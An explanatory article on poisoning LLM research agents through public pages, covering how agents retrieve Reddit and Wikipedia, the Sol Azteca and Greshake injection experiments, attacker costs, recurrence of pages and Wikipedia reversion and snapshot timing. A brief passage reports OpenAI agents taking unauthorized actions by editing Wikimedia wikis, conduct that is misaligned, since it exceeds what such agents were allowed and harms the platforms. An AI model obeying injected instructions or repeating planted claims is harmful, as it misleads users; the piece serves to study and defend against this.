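# Supply-chain attacks on LLM agents through poisoned public sources

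## How public pages reach an LLM and what a poisoned page can carry

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its training data ends at a certain date, so developers connect it to search engines, company documents and other outside sources. *Retrieval* means fetching text from such a source and placing it in the model's input beside the user's question. An *LLM agent* is a program in which a model searches, reads and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. *Research agents*, such as the commercial products OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, are LLM agents that run many searches for one question and write a report with citations.

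Agents read *user-generated content*, meaning pages that members of the public can contribute to, such as Wikipedia articles and Reddit threads. An attacker may be able to change what an agent tells its users by adding a sentence to a page the agent is likely to read, without breaking into the agent, the model or the search engine. A page with such an addition is a *poisoned page*. Because many applications read the same popular pages, one addition may reach the users of several. For this reason, some security researchers group the problem with supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a victim through something the victim depends on.

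### From an edit to an answer

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) experimented with a Reddit thread about places to eat in Austin, Texas. The route from such a thread to an agent's answer is easy to follow.

An attacker starts by adding text to a public page, and needs no special access to do this on Reddit or Wikipedia. A stranger can comment on Reddit but can't change what other people wrote, whereas Wikipedia usually lets strangers rewrite the article itself. A moderator or another editor may delete the addition, or may never notice it.

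Next comes the search engine, which answers from an index, a stored picture of the web that it refreshes from time to time. A new comment therefore becomes findable only after a delay. The same delay should also work in the attacker's favour, since the index may keep a comment for a while after a moderator has deleted it. (Developers who train models copy whole sites at a single moment, and a bad edit that happens to stand at that moment can end up in training data. That route has its own timing.)

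When a user asks an agent where to find good Mexican food, the agent turns the question into several search queries, and their wording changes from run to run. An outsider can't know the queries in advance, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary, because anyone can enter a few related questions into an ordinary search engine and note which editable pages keep turning up.

The search service returns links, each with a *search snippet*, a short extract of the page. Some agents give the model only the snippets, while others open the link and fetch the full text. Planted text makes up a much larger share of a snippet than of a full page. The snippets in the experiments ran to about 25 words, so a planted sentence of 12 words makes up roughly a third of what the model receives from that page. A full Reddit thread had a median length of about 1,000 words, and there the planted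 text appears among everyone else's comments.

An agent may also trim the full text of the pages it retrieves. Of the three open-source research agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked, STORM joins the text of all the pages it found and cuts the result at 4,000 words. Co-STORM cuts at 1,000 words for each turn of a conversation between its component agents. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest in meaning to the section it is writing. Any of these steps can remove a sentence at the bottom of a long thread. Reddit, however, blocks the simple page requests that all three programs make, so by default they work from Reddit snippets, where the planted sentence has the most influence. But the attacker does not choose which words the search engine extracts, and a comment low in the thread may never appear in the snippet. Zhang and colleagues avoided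 this problem by adding their sentence to the returned snippet themselves.

Last, the model produces output, which may be a report for a person to read, input to another program, or a command to a tool that sends an email, changes a file or installs a program. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier surveys often treated the model as the endpoint of an attack, when in practice it passes web content on to other applications. They list three common arrangements: agents built into a browser, which act inside the user's own sessions; model services that developers call from their own software; and company applications such as customer-service chatbots.

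### Why the model gets instructions and data in one stream

Nothing in an LLM enforces a distinction between instructions to follow and text to use only as information. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the retrieved pages and the model's own earlier output all arrive as one continuous sequence of *tokens*, the word fragments in which a model processes text. Developers add labels called role tags to mark which parts come from the system, the user, a tool and so on. Training teaches the model to rank these roles. It should follow the system and the user, and use tool output, which includes web pages, without taking orders from it.

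But the labels are part of the sequence too, and the model has to learn to respect them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a text. They found that this representation depends more on how the text sounds than on how it is labelled.

Mixing commands with content is an old mistake in engineering. Telephone switches once took commands as tones on the same line that carried voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command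 and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that LLMs will get a fix of this kind. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, he argues that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions from the right source, or marking retrieved text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not make. He concludes that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what the system can do when that happens. If the model can call a tool, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool.

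This argument is about guarantees, and is no reason to think that a typical hidden instruction on a web page works. A well-trained model may ignore nearly all such instructions. Only experiments can show how often models fail.

### Planted claims and injected instructions

A poisoned page can carry a *planted claim*, which is a false or promotional statement that the attacker wants the model to repeat as fact. It can also carry an *indirect prompt injection*, which is text in retrieved content that the attacker wants the model to obey as an instruction.

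Zhang and colleagues invented a restaurant, Sol Azteca, and added one sentence recommending it to the search snippet for the Austin Reddit thread. They intercepted the search results on their own machines and changed nothing on Reddit. Without the sentence, Co-STORM's report named real restaurants. With it, the report still praised one of these, but then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" for authentic Mexican food and cited the thread. This wording presented a single recommendation as a general reputation.

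*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, gives an equally harmless example of a program obeying a retrieved instruction. In one demonstration, a chat program built on GPT-4 fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server and from then on answered its user in a pirate accent. The retrieved text changed how the program behaved without making any claim about pirates.

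The two kinds of attack differ in whether they need the model to follow instructions from a source that should have no authority. Grammar is not a reliable way to tell them apart, since the Sol Azteca sentence is in the imperative but addresses a hungry person, not the model. The output is not reliable either, since an injected instruction can also produce a falsehood. Greshake and colleagues used one to make Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot of the time, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

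An LLM that perfectly separated instructions from data would stop injected instructions, but planted claims would still work because they arrive as data, which the model is supposed to use. For example, a user who asks about restaurants hopes the agent will find recommendations on Reddit. To reject a false one, the agent would have to recognize that it is false or at least poorly supported, which even a good reader of restaurant tips often cannot do.

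### The 2023 paper and its Wikipedia page

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work on it assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues examined the case where the user is innocent and the injected text comes from a third party. They concluded that anyone able to place text where a model will retrieve it can try to steer the model remotely, and they catalogued possible harms, including data theft, fraud and manipulated summaries.

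In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks for information about Albert Einstein and the program retrieves a doctored Wikipedia page. A comment in the page's markup, invisible to an ordinary visitor, contains a short instruction to search for a particular keyword. That search returns a second, longer set of instructions, which the attacker doesn't need to disguise because the user never sees it.

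All of this took place in a mock-up application that the researchers wrote themselves. Its search tool returned content they had prepared, and it could not make requests to real websites. Nobody edited the real article. The researchers declined to try the same thing on Bing Chat because they would have had to publish an injection for the search engine to index. Their Bing Chat tests, including the one about the Nobel Prize, instead put the instructions in a local file and opened it in Microsoft's browser, where the chat sidebar could read whatever page was open.

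The paper showed that a model will sometimes obey text from a page once that text is in its context. It left measuring success rates to later work, reporting only that its prompts had often worked on the first attempt. It also could not show that a hostile edit to Wikipedia would last long enough for an agent to read it, or that a search would return the edited page.

### What makes it a supply-chain attack

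In ordinary software, a supply-chain attack targets a component that other programs depend on. Many Python programs, for example, use numpy, a library for numerical work. Someone who slips malicious code into such a library reaches every program that depends on it without having to attack each one directly.

*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a type of survey whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", extends the idea to what an agent picks up while it runs. With a conventional dependency, a developer names the library in advance, and the name resolves to one file with one hash before the program goes into service. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A matching hash shows that the code is the same code somebody chose, so a check made once remains valid, although the hash can't show that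 the code is harmless.

A live web page offers nothing comparable. The agent finds it during a task, without a developer having selected it. Pages are supposed to change, so there is no expected fingerprint to check against, and an earlier inspection is little evidence of what a page contains now. Wikipedia keeps old revisions, so a developer could in principle restrict an agent to one approved version of each article, but the agent would then lose the up-to-date information the developer gave it a search engine to find.

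Yang and colleagues call the attacker in this setting a "runtime supplier". The attacker leaves text in wikis, forums or code repositories, where it does nothing until an agent retrieves it. Yang and colleagues contrast this with the better-known man-in-the-middle attack, which tampers with the connection between two computers. A runtime supplier leaves the connection intact, and the agent receives exactly what the site is serving, so checking the site's identity does not detect the attack.

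Yang and colleagues' running example is a hypothetical LLM agent told to book a flight to Berlin and a hotel. While searching for hotels, it finds a blog claiming that one of them gives a corporate discount through an outside booking service. The agent then downloads and runs a Python library that the blog suggests. The paper defines the attack by the moment at which retrieved data turns into an instruction, which somewhat obscures another possibility. The agent may simply have believed the discount was real and looked for a way to get it. If so, a planted claim was enough to make it run a stranger's code.

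The supply-chain comparison fits best in how many users one poisoned source can affect. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) makes this point about chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning they answer from a stored collection of documents. One poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and an attacker may be able to add it to the collection just by submitting a product review or a support ticket. On the open web, a poisoned page can also affect users of different products. Zhang and colleagues found that different research agents using the same search service retrieved some of the same editable pages.

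The supply-chain analogy is weaker when it comes to how reliably the poisoned source gets loaded. A program that depends on numpy loads it every time, but an agent reads a particular Reddit thread only when a search returns it, so an attacker who has edited the thread reaches only some of the agent's runs. Not everyone applies the "supply chain" label to poisoned pages, either. The Open Web Application Security Project's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications, which Singh and colleagues use as their framework, uses the term for compromised plugins, interfaces and dependencies, and classifies hostile instructions in web pages as prompt injection.

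### Four conditions for harm

A poisoned page can do damage only if the edit survives until an agent reads it, a search returns the page, the model repeats the claim or obeys the instruction, and nobody stops the result before it takes effect.

Zhang and colleagues put the middle of this chain into a formula. They call the share of runs in which the poisoned text comes back to the agent the *exposure rate*, Pr[E]. Among those runs, the share whose output names what the attacker planted is the *conditional mention rate*, Pr[M | E]. In their experiments the planted name never appeared in a report without exposure, so the overall rate is the product:

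Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

The other two conditions can go in the same way, each probability taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded:

Pr[harm] = Pr[survives] × Pr[retrieved] × Pr[repeated or obeyed] × Pr[not stopped]

In a hypothetical attack, a poisoned edit has a 50% chance of still being on the page, a search returns it 60% of the time, the model repeats it in half of those cases, and readers let 90% of the results through. The overall success rate is 13.5%. An experiment that places the text directly in the model's input treats the first two probabilities as 100%. It would report 50%, which is accurate only as the rate at which the model repeats text it has been given.

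For a long time, experiments normally ensured that the model would read the hostile text. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, describe the usual methods: a test user asks the assistant to deal with "the latest email", which is the hostile one, or the document collection contains only a single hostile text. When they instead put ordinary injected text into 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions, the system never retrieved it. They then built a short prefix that gets such text retrieved almost every time, so the retrieval barrier is not a reliable defense, but a study that skips it still leaves out a real obstacle. Editing a page that already ranks well is a different case from adding a new document, because the page already has a ranking and the new document has to earn one.

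Survival fits the formula least well because it is a length of time. An edit that lasts an hour on a page that agents read constantly may cause more bad answers than one that lasts a year on a page nobody asks about. For a given page, the expected number of bad answers is the number of relevant questions people ask agents while the poisoned text is available, multiplied by the other three rates. *Reversion time*, the time between a bad edit and its removal, therefore matters as much as the attacker's skill with words.

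People can intervene at either end. In *source review*, a site's editors or moderators check text before or after it appears on the page, which affects whether it survives there. In *output review*, a person checks what the model wrote or is about to do. An agent that acts without asking for approval gets no output review. A research report has a reader who can follow its citations, but in a live version of the Austin case the citation would hold up. Anyone who clicked on it while the comment was still up would find a Reddit thread in which somebody does recommend Sol Azteca.

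## Measurements of what agents read, and why attackers choose public sources

An attacker who wants agents to read a text can publish it on a new website or add it to a page that people and search engines already use. Neither costs much. The choice affects how soon a search returns the text, who can delete it and how well the attacker can hide it.

### The attacker's own page or an existing one

A new website has no standing in search results, and gaining some is hard enough to sustain a search-optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year (figure cited by Zhang and colleagues). *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an established site helps. The researchers recorded which sites ten AI search products cite most, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese service Doubao. They then compared articles on often-cited sites with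 articles on rarely cited ones, using five matched pairs of topics with little competing material. The articles on often-cited sites appeared in answers sooner. The best result on a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and a WordPress blog that the researchers hosted themselves had no citations after a week and 40 posts.

In another test, eight of the ten products cited the researchers' posts about a made-up concept within seven days. Nobody else had written about the concept, and a week is a short trial for a new blog. The experiments are good evidence that a new page does better on an established site, but they don't show what would happen with a question that thousands of pages already answer.

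Publishing on the established sites was easy. Of 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tried, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting, and 18 either published posts within minutes or showed no sign of review. The researchers also paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts across five platforms in 28 minutes, and within an hour one AI search product had cited one of them. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such promotion works.

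These were all new posts. An attacker who instead edits or comments on an existing popular page can also check beforehand that agents retrieve it. Harold Triedman, one of Zhang's co-authors, told Indicator that a test run costs about two cents and that a couple of hundred dollars pays for a large-scale evaluation. At that price, $200 buys about 10,000 runs.

Text on an established site also gains some of the site's reputation, because readers recognize Reddit and Wikipedia in a list of citations. A developer can block a hostile website and lose nothing, but blocking Reddit would remove a lot of useful advice along with the bad comment.

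Attackers who use public sites give up some control. Moderators and other editors can delete the text, and Zhang and colleagues expect that an attacker in a heavily moderated community may have to keep reposting it. A private website has no moderators, and its owner can hide text in the page's code, where human visitors won't notice it, or serve agents a different page from the one people see. Reddit generates its own pages and shows a comment's words to everyone. Wikipedia allows comments hidden from readers in an article's source, but other editors can see them when they review a change.

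Public pages therefore suit planted claims better than injected instructions. A comment that gives AI systems orders looks strange to a moderator, while a planted restaurant tip looks like an ordinary comment. An attacker can also combine a public page with another page, as in Greshake and colleagues' Wikipedia scenario, where a short hidden instruction on the public page sent the program to a longer instruction elsewhere.

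### How often the same pages come back

The value of attacking a public page depends on how often agents retrieve it. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran research agents on unaltered search results before attempting any attacks. They wrote 230 questions on 199 topics where user-generated content was likely to appear and manipulation could do harm. A language model reworded each question ten times, and for some topics the researchers filled in different cities or products. From the resulting 4,334 questions, they sampled 11 clusters containing 176 questions in total. The clusters cover topics such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing a dating app, buying antivirus software and investing in cryptocurrency.

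The study counted eight sites as user-generated: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. It could log every page the three open-source agents retrieved, but only the citations in the finished reports from the two commercial products.

| System | Pages retrieved per question | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
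| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not observable | not observable | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | not observable | not observable | 0.4% |

The percentages are similar, but the number of targets differs greatly. STORM retrieved about five user-generated pages per question, while OmniThink retrieved between one and two. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages for every open-source agent, and 71% for Co-STORM.

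A large share for Reddit as a whole would be of little use to an attacker if every question led to a different thread. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a *recurrence score* for a single page:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)], summed over all questions q in Q

Here Q is a cluster of related questions, and R_A(q) is the set of pages that agent A retrieves for question q. The bracketed term equals 1 if page u is in that set and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of questions in the cluster for which the agent retrieves the page. A thread retrieved for 8 of 16 questions scores 0.5. One YouTube video had the maximum score of 1 because OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 questions in a cluster of product comparisons.

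Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions in the same cluster. STORM had 163 recurring user-generated pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. The counts varied widely between clusters. For questions about cancelling Comcast, STORM had 48, Co-STORM 20 and OmniThink 8. For weight-loss supplements, STORM had one and the others had none, perhaps because health authorities' websites fill the search results for that topic. All three agents had at least one recurring page in each of the other ten clusters.

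The questions within a cluster are largely rewordings of one another, so recurrence across them shows that an attacker doesn't need to guess a user's phrasing. It is weaker evidence that one thread would reach people who ask different things about the same subject. Recurrence also doesn't guarantee that the agent will read text written by an outsider. For a YouTube video, these agents use only the surrounding text, such as the title, description and any available comments, and an outsider can write only the comments.

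The agents often relied on the same pages. Of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages, 37 also recurred for STORM, as did 23 of OmniThink's 40. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap as a Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either, and got values between 0.125 and 0.204. These look low partly because STORM's list is much longer than the others. But all three agents used the same Google-based search service, so the overlap may be smaller between products that search different indexes. Liu and colleagues compared the 20 sites cited most by each of the ten commercial products they studied and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.201, or about six or seven shared sites per pair. The Chinese and English products drew on largely separate sets of sites.

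Of the two commercial research agents, Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages far more often. It cited them 623 times in 5,157 citations, and 102 of those pages recurred within a cluster. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity, Comcast's internet service, 19 times. OpenAI Deep Research cited user-generated pages three times in 748 citations. A later dataset, *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), shows a similar contrast between the two companies' ordinary chatbots. It covers 651 questions asked repeatedly between June and September 2026. Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations, while 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to companies' own websites.

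OpenAI's three citations don't establish that its agent avoids Reddit, because it may have retrieved Reddit threads and discarded them, or used them without citing them. Among the open-source agents, STORM cited 4,956 of the 5,007 pages it retrieved, but OmniThink cited only 428 of 1,043. A count of cited pages is therefore a minimum for the number an agent read. The percentage of user-generated content, however, may be higher or lower among all the pages an agent read than among those it cited.

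### Wikipedia's share

Zhang and colleagues usually mention Reddit and Wikipedia together, but Wikipedia contributed very little to their results. They don't report it separately. It belongs to a residual group with Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora, and this group makes up 7.9% of user-generated pages for Co-STORM, 8.6% for STORM and 5.7% for OmniThink. Multiplying by the user-generated share of everything retrieved gives:

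- Co-STORM: 16.7% × 7.9% ≈ 1.3%
- STORM: 18.7% × 8.6% ≈ 1.6%
- OmniThink: 23.4% × 5.7% ≈ 1.3%

Even if every page in the group came from Wikipedia, it would account for at most about 1.3 to 1.6% of retrieved pages. The share is low largely because Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a dishonest seller would want to influence, and people rarely use an encyclopedia for topics such as canceling a subscription or finding brunch.

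Wikipedia makes up a larger share of sources when the questions are factual. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of generative search engines, found that English Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of all citations, compared with 1.6% for Reddit. The US Environmental Protection Agency, the United Nations and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also ranked in the top ten, which suggests that many of the questions concerned science and public policy. Wikipedia's share is more than twice the maximum for Zhang and colleagues' agents, although the audit's figure is based on citations and theirs on retrieved pages.

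How often ChatGPT cites sources like Reddit depends strongly on the topic. In May 2026, reviews and user-generated content made up 28.9% of its most frequent citations in the United States overall, but 54.1% for travel questions, according to data from the analytics company Similarweb reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions*.

How often LLMs cite a site can also change within months. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* put Wikipedia at 13.2% of ChatGPT's US citations in January and February 2026, and Reddit at 12.0%. Ahrefs, another analytics company, measures the share of answers that cite a site at least once, which gives higher figures when answers have several citations. By that measure, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia in 14.1% of US answers in March 2026 and 2.9% in September, while Reddit fell from 19.1% to 2.3%, according to Search Engine Journal's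 *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*. Part of Reddit's decline came abruptly in August, when its share of ChatGPT Search citations fell from an average of 3.83% (mid-July to 7 August) to 0.52% (from mid-August), according to data from the tracking firm Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Semrush, which sells similar tools, had also recorded sharp drops for both sites in September 2025.

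These companies sell their data to marketers and choose their own questions, so their percentages are poor estimates of what ordinary users see. The size of the recent drops is more credible, because separate companies recorded Reddit's decline. An attacker who chose Reddit from a table published in the spring would have been using outdated figures by the autumn, at least for ChatGPT.

ChatGPT may still read Reddit as much as before, even though it cites the site less. It sometimes restricts a search to one named website, and in a worldwide Ahrefs sample from August and September 2026, Reddit was still the ninth most frequent choice. ChatGPT was evidently still searching for Reddit pages specifically, while citing the site in few of its US answers. However, only 14.4% of the 66.6 million free, logged-out answers in that sample involved any web search. In the rest, a newly poisoned page could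 not have reached the model through live search, however popular it was.

Counts by site also don't show how often each page is cited, which matters most to someone choosing a page to edit. *Synthetic Sources?* attributes 1,189 citations to English Wikipedia. If these were spread over a thousand articles, editing one would affect almost no answers in the sample, but if they were concentrated in twenty, one edit could affect many. Finding out how concentrated they are would require a recurrence score for factual questions.

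### Political questions and the content-injection barrier

Two studies of questions about political parties sort sources by how hard it is for an outsider to publish on them. The first, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), introduced the term *content-injection barrier* for this difficulty, and the later study also uses it. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities* put 280 questions about nine Japanese and five American parties to search-enabled versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five times each, and collected the 4,200 answers on a single day in September 2025.

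The researchers assign barrier levels by type of publisher and do not measure how hard it is to publish on each site. They first set aside the official websites of the party in question, which they call primary sources, and those of rival parties. Two language models then identify the publisher of every other cited page from its web address and registration record, and the researchers settle any disagreements. Sites where users or owners publish freely, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, are low-barrier. News organizations and companies with editors are medium-barrier, and universities and governments are high-barrier.

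This scale puts a Reddit thread and an attacker's brand-new website in the same category, although Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests their chances of being cited are very different. It also ignores differences within a site, so a closely watched Wikipedia article and a neglected one would get the same score.

Low-barrier sources made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties and 19.9% on Japanese parties, compared with 7.2% for GPT-5 on Japanese parties. The paper's summary gives an overall share of about 30%, but of the shares the paper states for individual systems, only Gemini's on American parties is close to that. For GPT-5 on American parties, low-barrier sources and rival parties together made up less than 8% of citations, based on its shares for primary, medium-barrier and high-barrier sources. Official party pages supplied 61 to 63% of citations on Japanese parties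 for all three systems. On American parties, they supplied 44% for GPT-5 and 27 to 28% for the other two.

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki et al., 2026) repeated the measurement on 3,861 answers from May 2026, with new questions and a newer Gemini model, 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 now cited almost no low-barrier sources, at most 0.1% in either country, while Gemini's share was 12.9% for American parties and 17.2% for Japanese ones. Because the questions also changed, we can't tell from the comparison with 2025 how much the systems changed, but the large gap between GPT-5 and Gemini appears in both studies.

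The later study also gave the systems descriptions of their users, such as a well-informed conservative or a well-informed progressive, but these barely changed the mix of sources. The mix depended much more on which party the question was about. GPT-5 took 86.8% of its citations from official party pages for American opposition parties, but 10.3% for the governing Republicans. Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that governing parties are more exposed to poisoning. The American evidence for this is shaky because it compares one large party with a group that combines the Democrats and three small parties. In the 2025 study, answers about both large parties relied heavily on outside sources, so a party's size may matter more than whether it governs. The outside sources on the Republicans were also mostly medium-barrier ones such as news sites, which a stranger can't edit directly.

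The differences may come partly from the search and partly from how the model chooses among the results. To separate the two, Mochizuki and colleagues compared the 2026 citations with the top ten results from Brave, an independent search engine, because the products don't disclose their own results. Claude and Gemini tended to cite few official pages where Brave also returned few, which suggests that the search explains the low numbers. This explanation fits GPT-5 poorly, because its share of official pages differed from Brave's by 22 to 50 percentage points on average, depending on the country and the type of party. GPT-5's own search may return different pages, or the model may select more strictly from the results.

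Both studies found that systems often cite low-barrier sources without reflecting them closely in the answer. For Japanese parties, low-barrier sources accounted for 17.2% of Gemini's citations but only 9.8% of the answer text attached to citations. The researchers also split each answer and each cited page into sentences, scored every pairing for similarity of meaning, and kept the highest score for each page. In GPT-5's Japanese answers in 2026, official party pages made up 42% of the sources with weak matches and 89% of those with close matches. Low-barrier sources were generally more common among the weak matches, although Claude's American answers were an exception.

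This offers only limited reassurance about planted claims. A successful attack could still produce a low score, because an answer can repeat a product name from a forum comment in a sentence that otherwise has little in common with the comment. The method also favours long pages, because a party manifesto has far more sentences that could match by chance than a short post does.

A high score also does not show that the model accepted a claim, since an answer may repeat a statement in order to dispute it. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by separately recording whether a report cites the poisoned page and whether it names what the attacker planted. In their emulated attacks with a single poisoned snippet, Co-STORM cited the poisoned page in every report for which it received the page, but named the planted product or business in only about half of those reports.

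## Edit histories and reviewer studies: how long a bad edit survives

Planted text on a popular page helps an attacker only while it remains there or in a copy that agents still read. Wikipedia is the easiest site for studying how long such text lasts, because it publishes its edits with exact times, including edits that undo earlier ones.

### How Wikipedia reviews edits

On most Wikipedia articles, changes appear immediately and source review happens afterwards. Volunteers patrol a list of recent changes, and many also watch particular articles. Anyone who finds a bad edit can revert it by restoring the earlier version. Programs also revert edits. ClueBot NG, which has run on the English edition since 2010, uses a neural network to recognize likely vandalism and can revert it faster than a person could. An edit filter also checks each change against a list of conditions and can block any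 that match.

Some controls can stop a bad edit before the public sees it. Administrators can protect a page so that only users with certain privileges can edit it. Wikipedia's software can also hold changes by new users until an experienced editor approves them. The German edition does this for nearly all its articles, and the English edition only for selected pages. Until a change is approved, visitors who aren't logged in, presumably including most agents, see the last approved version. The approving editor mainly looks for vandalism, though, so a false sentence that sounds reasonable may get through.

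On Reddit, volunteer moderators decide what to remove from each community, and other users can only downvote a comment, reply to it or report it. Wikipedia expects claims to have a published source, so an editor can delete an unsupported sentence without proving it false, whereas a restaurant tip on a forum needs no source. Outsiders can't normally see a log of what Reddit's moderators removed and when. The reversion times below are therefore weak evidence about Reddit, which supplied most of the user-generated pages in Zhang and colleagues' measurements.

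### Rules on AI-written text

LLMs have made it easy to produce text that sounds like an encyclopedia, and Wikipedia's editors have responded with new rules. On 20 March 2026, volunteers on the English edition accepted a policy against using LLMs to write articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) notes that an earlier rule had covered only articles generated "from scratch"; the new one also covers rewriting. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes its two exceptions, which let editors use an LLM to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and to translate articles from another language edition. The German edition had already voted for a broad ban in February, with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated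 articles, AI may only assist*.

These rules concern how people produce text, not whether it is true, so an attacker who wants to plant one sentence can get around them by writing it by hand. The new software checks have the same limit. Since autumn 2026, for example, Wikipedia's editing tool has warned people who paste text that still contains a chatbot's metadata. This warning will catch careless contributors more often than attackers.

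The effect on reviewers' time may matter more. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of a volunteer project that removes AI-written material, says that Pangram's detector flagged about 20% of new English articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025, and 15 or 16% in early 2026. She considers these figures a conservative minimum, and says the drop could mean either that the rules are working or that models are improving faster than the detector. She also says that citations that don't support the text are "extremely commonplace". A deliberately false citation attracts less attention when honest contributors often make the same mistake.

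Some unwanted edits now come from agents themselves. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, reports that OpenAI agents took unauthorized actions, including editing wikis, on the platforms of Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia.

### How quickly editors revert

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used the public edit history of English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how long edits lasted before being reverted. Making bad edits and timing their removal would have been more accurate, but the researchers considered that unethical. They identified reversions by searching edit comments for typical phrases, assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two.

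About half of the reversions came within 5 minutes and about 90% within a day. Roughly 35% took more than half an hour and 32% more than an hour, so only about 3% came between the thirtieth and the sixtieth minute. An edit that lasts half an hour has probably been missed by the people and programs checking recent changes, and may remain until someone reads the article closely.

The method tends to underestimate how long bad edits survive. If the bad edit was not the latest one, the researchers measured from a later, innocent edit. Quick automatic reversions are also probably overrepresented, because bots write standard comments that are easy to search for, while a person who corrects a false sentence may leave no recognizable phrase. Some of the edits in the data were not bad, since editors also revert each other in honest disagreements.

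### From survival time to readings

If agents read a page 100 times an hour (an illustrative rate), they read an edit that lasts 5 minutes about 8 times and one that lasts a day 2,400 times. The table applies this rate to 100 edits whose survival times follow Carlini and colleagues' figures.

| Time until reversion | Edits | Readings per edit | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 50 | at most 8 | at most about 420 |
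| 5 minutes to 1 hour | 18 | 8 to 100 | at most 1,800 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 22 | 100 to 2,400 | at least 2,200 |
| More than 1 day | 10 | at least 2,400 | at least 24,000 |

The 68 edits that disappear within an hour account for at most about 2,200 readings, and the other 32 for at least 26,200, or 92% of the total. The median edit gets about 8 readings, but the mean is at least 262. The median survival time of five minutes, which people usually cite to show that Wikipedia corrects itself, is therefore a poor measure of exposure. If bots instantly removed the half of the edits that now disappear fastest, agents would still read planted text nearly as often.

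This calculation assumes that slow reversions are as common on busy pages as on quiet ones. They are probably less common on busy pages, which are likely to have more people watching them, so the real share is likely to be lower than 92%. Even when a model reads the claim, it gives a wrong answer only if it repeats it.

Many agents read a copy of the page in a search index or cache instead of the live page. Suppose a search engine copies the page once a day, and all agents use that copy, reading it 2,400 times a day. An edit that lasts 5 minutes has a 1 in 288 chance of being copied. If it is, agents read it 2,400 times before the next copy, even though an editor removed it from Wikipedia within minutes. The average is about 8 readings per edit, the same as for the live page.

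A copy that lags behind therefore replaces a small exposure from every bad edit with a large exposure from a few of them, but the lag alone doesn't raise average exposure. The average does rise if the search engine adds new text faster than it removes deleted text, or if the attacker knows when the next copy is due.

### Edits that end up in a snapshot

Wikipedia's official snapshots were taken on a schedule that an attacker could know. Wikipedia discourages developers from crawling the live site and offers these complete copies for download instead. Many models have been trained on them. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader dataset. A company can also load a snapshot into a chatbot's document collection, and the chatbot then keeps using the old text until somebody replaces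 it.

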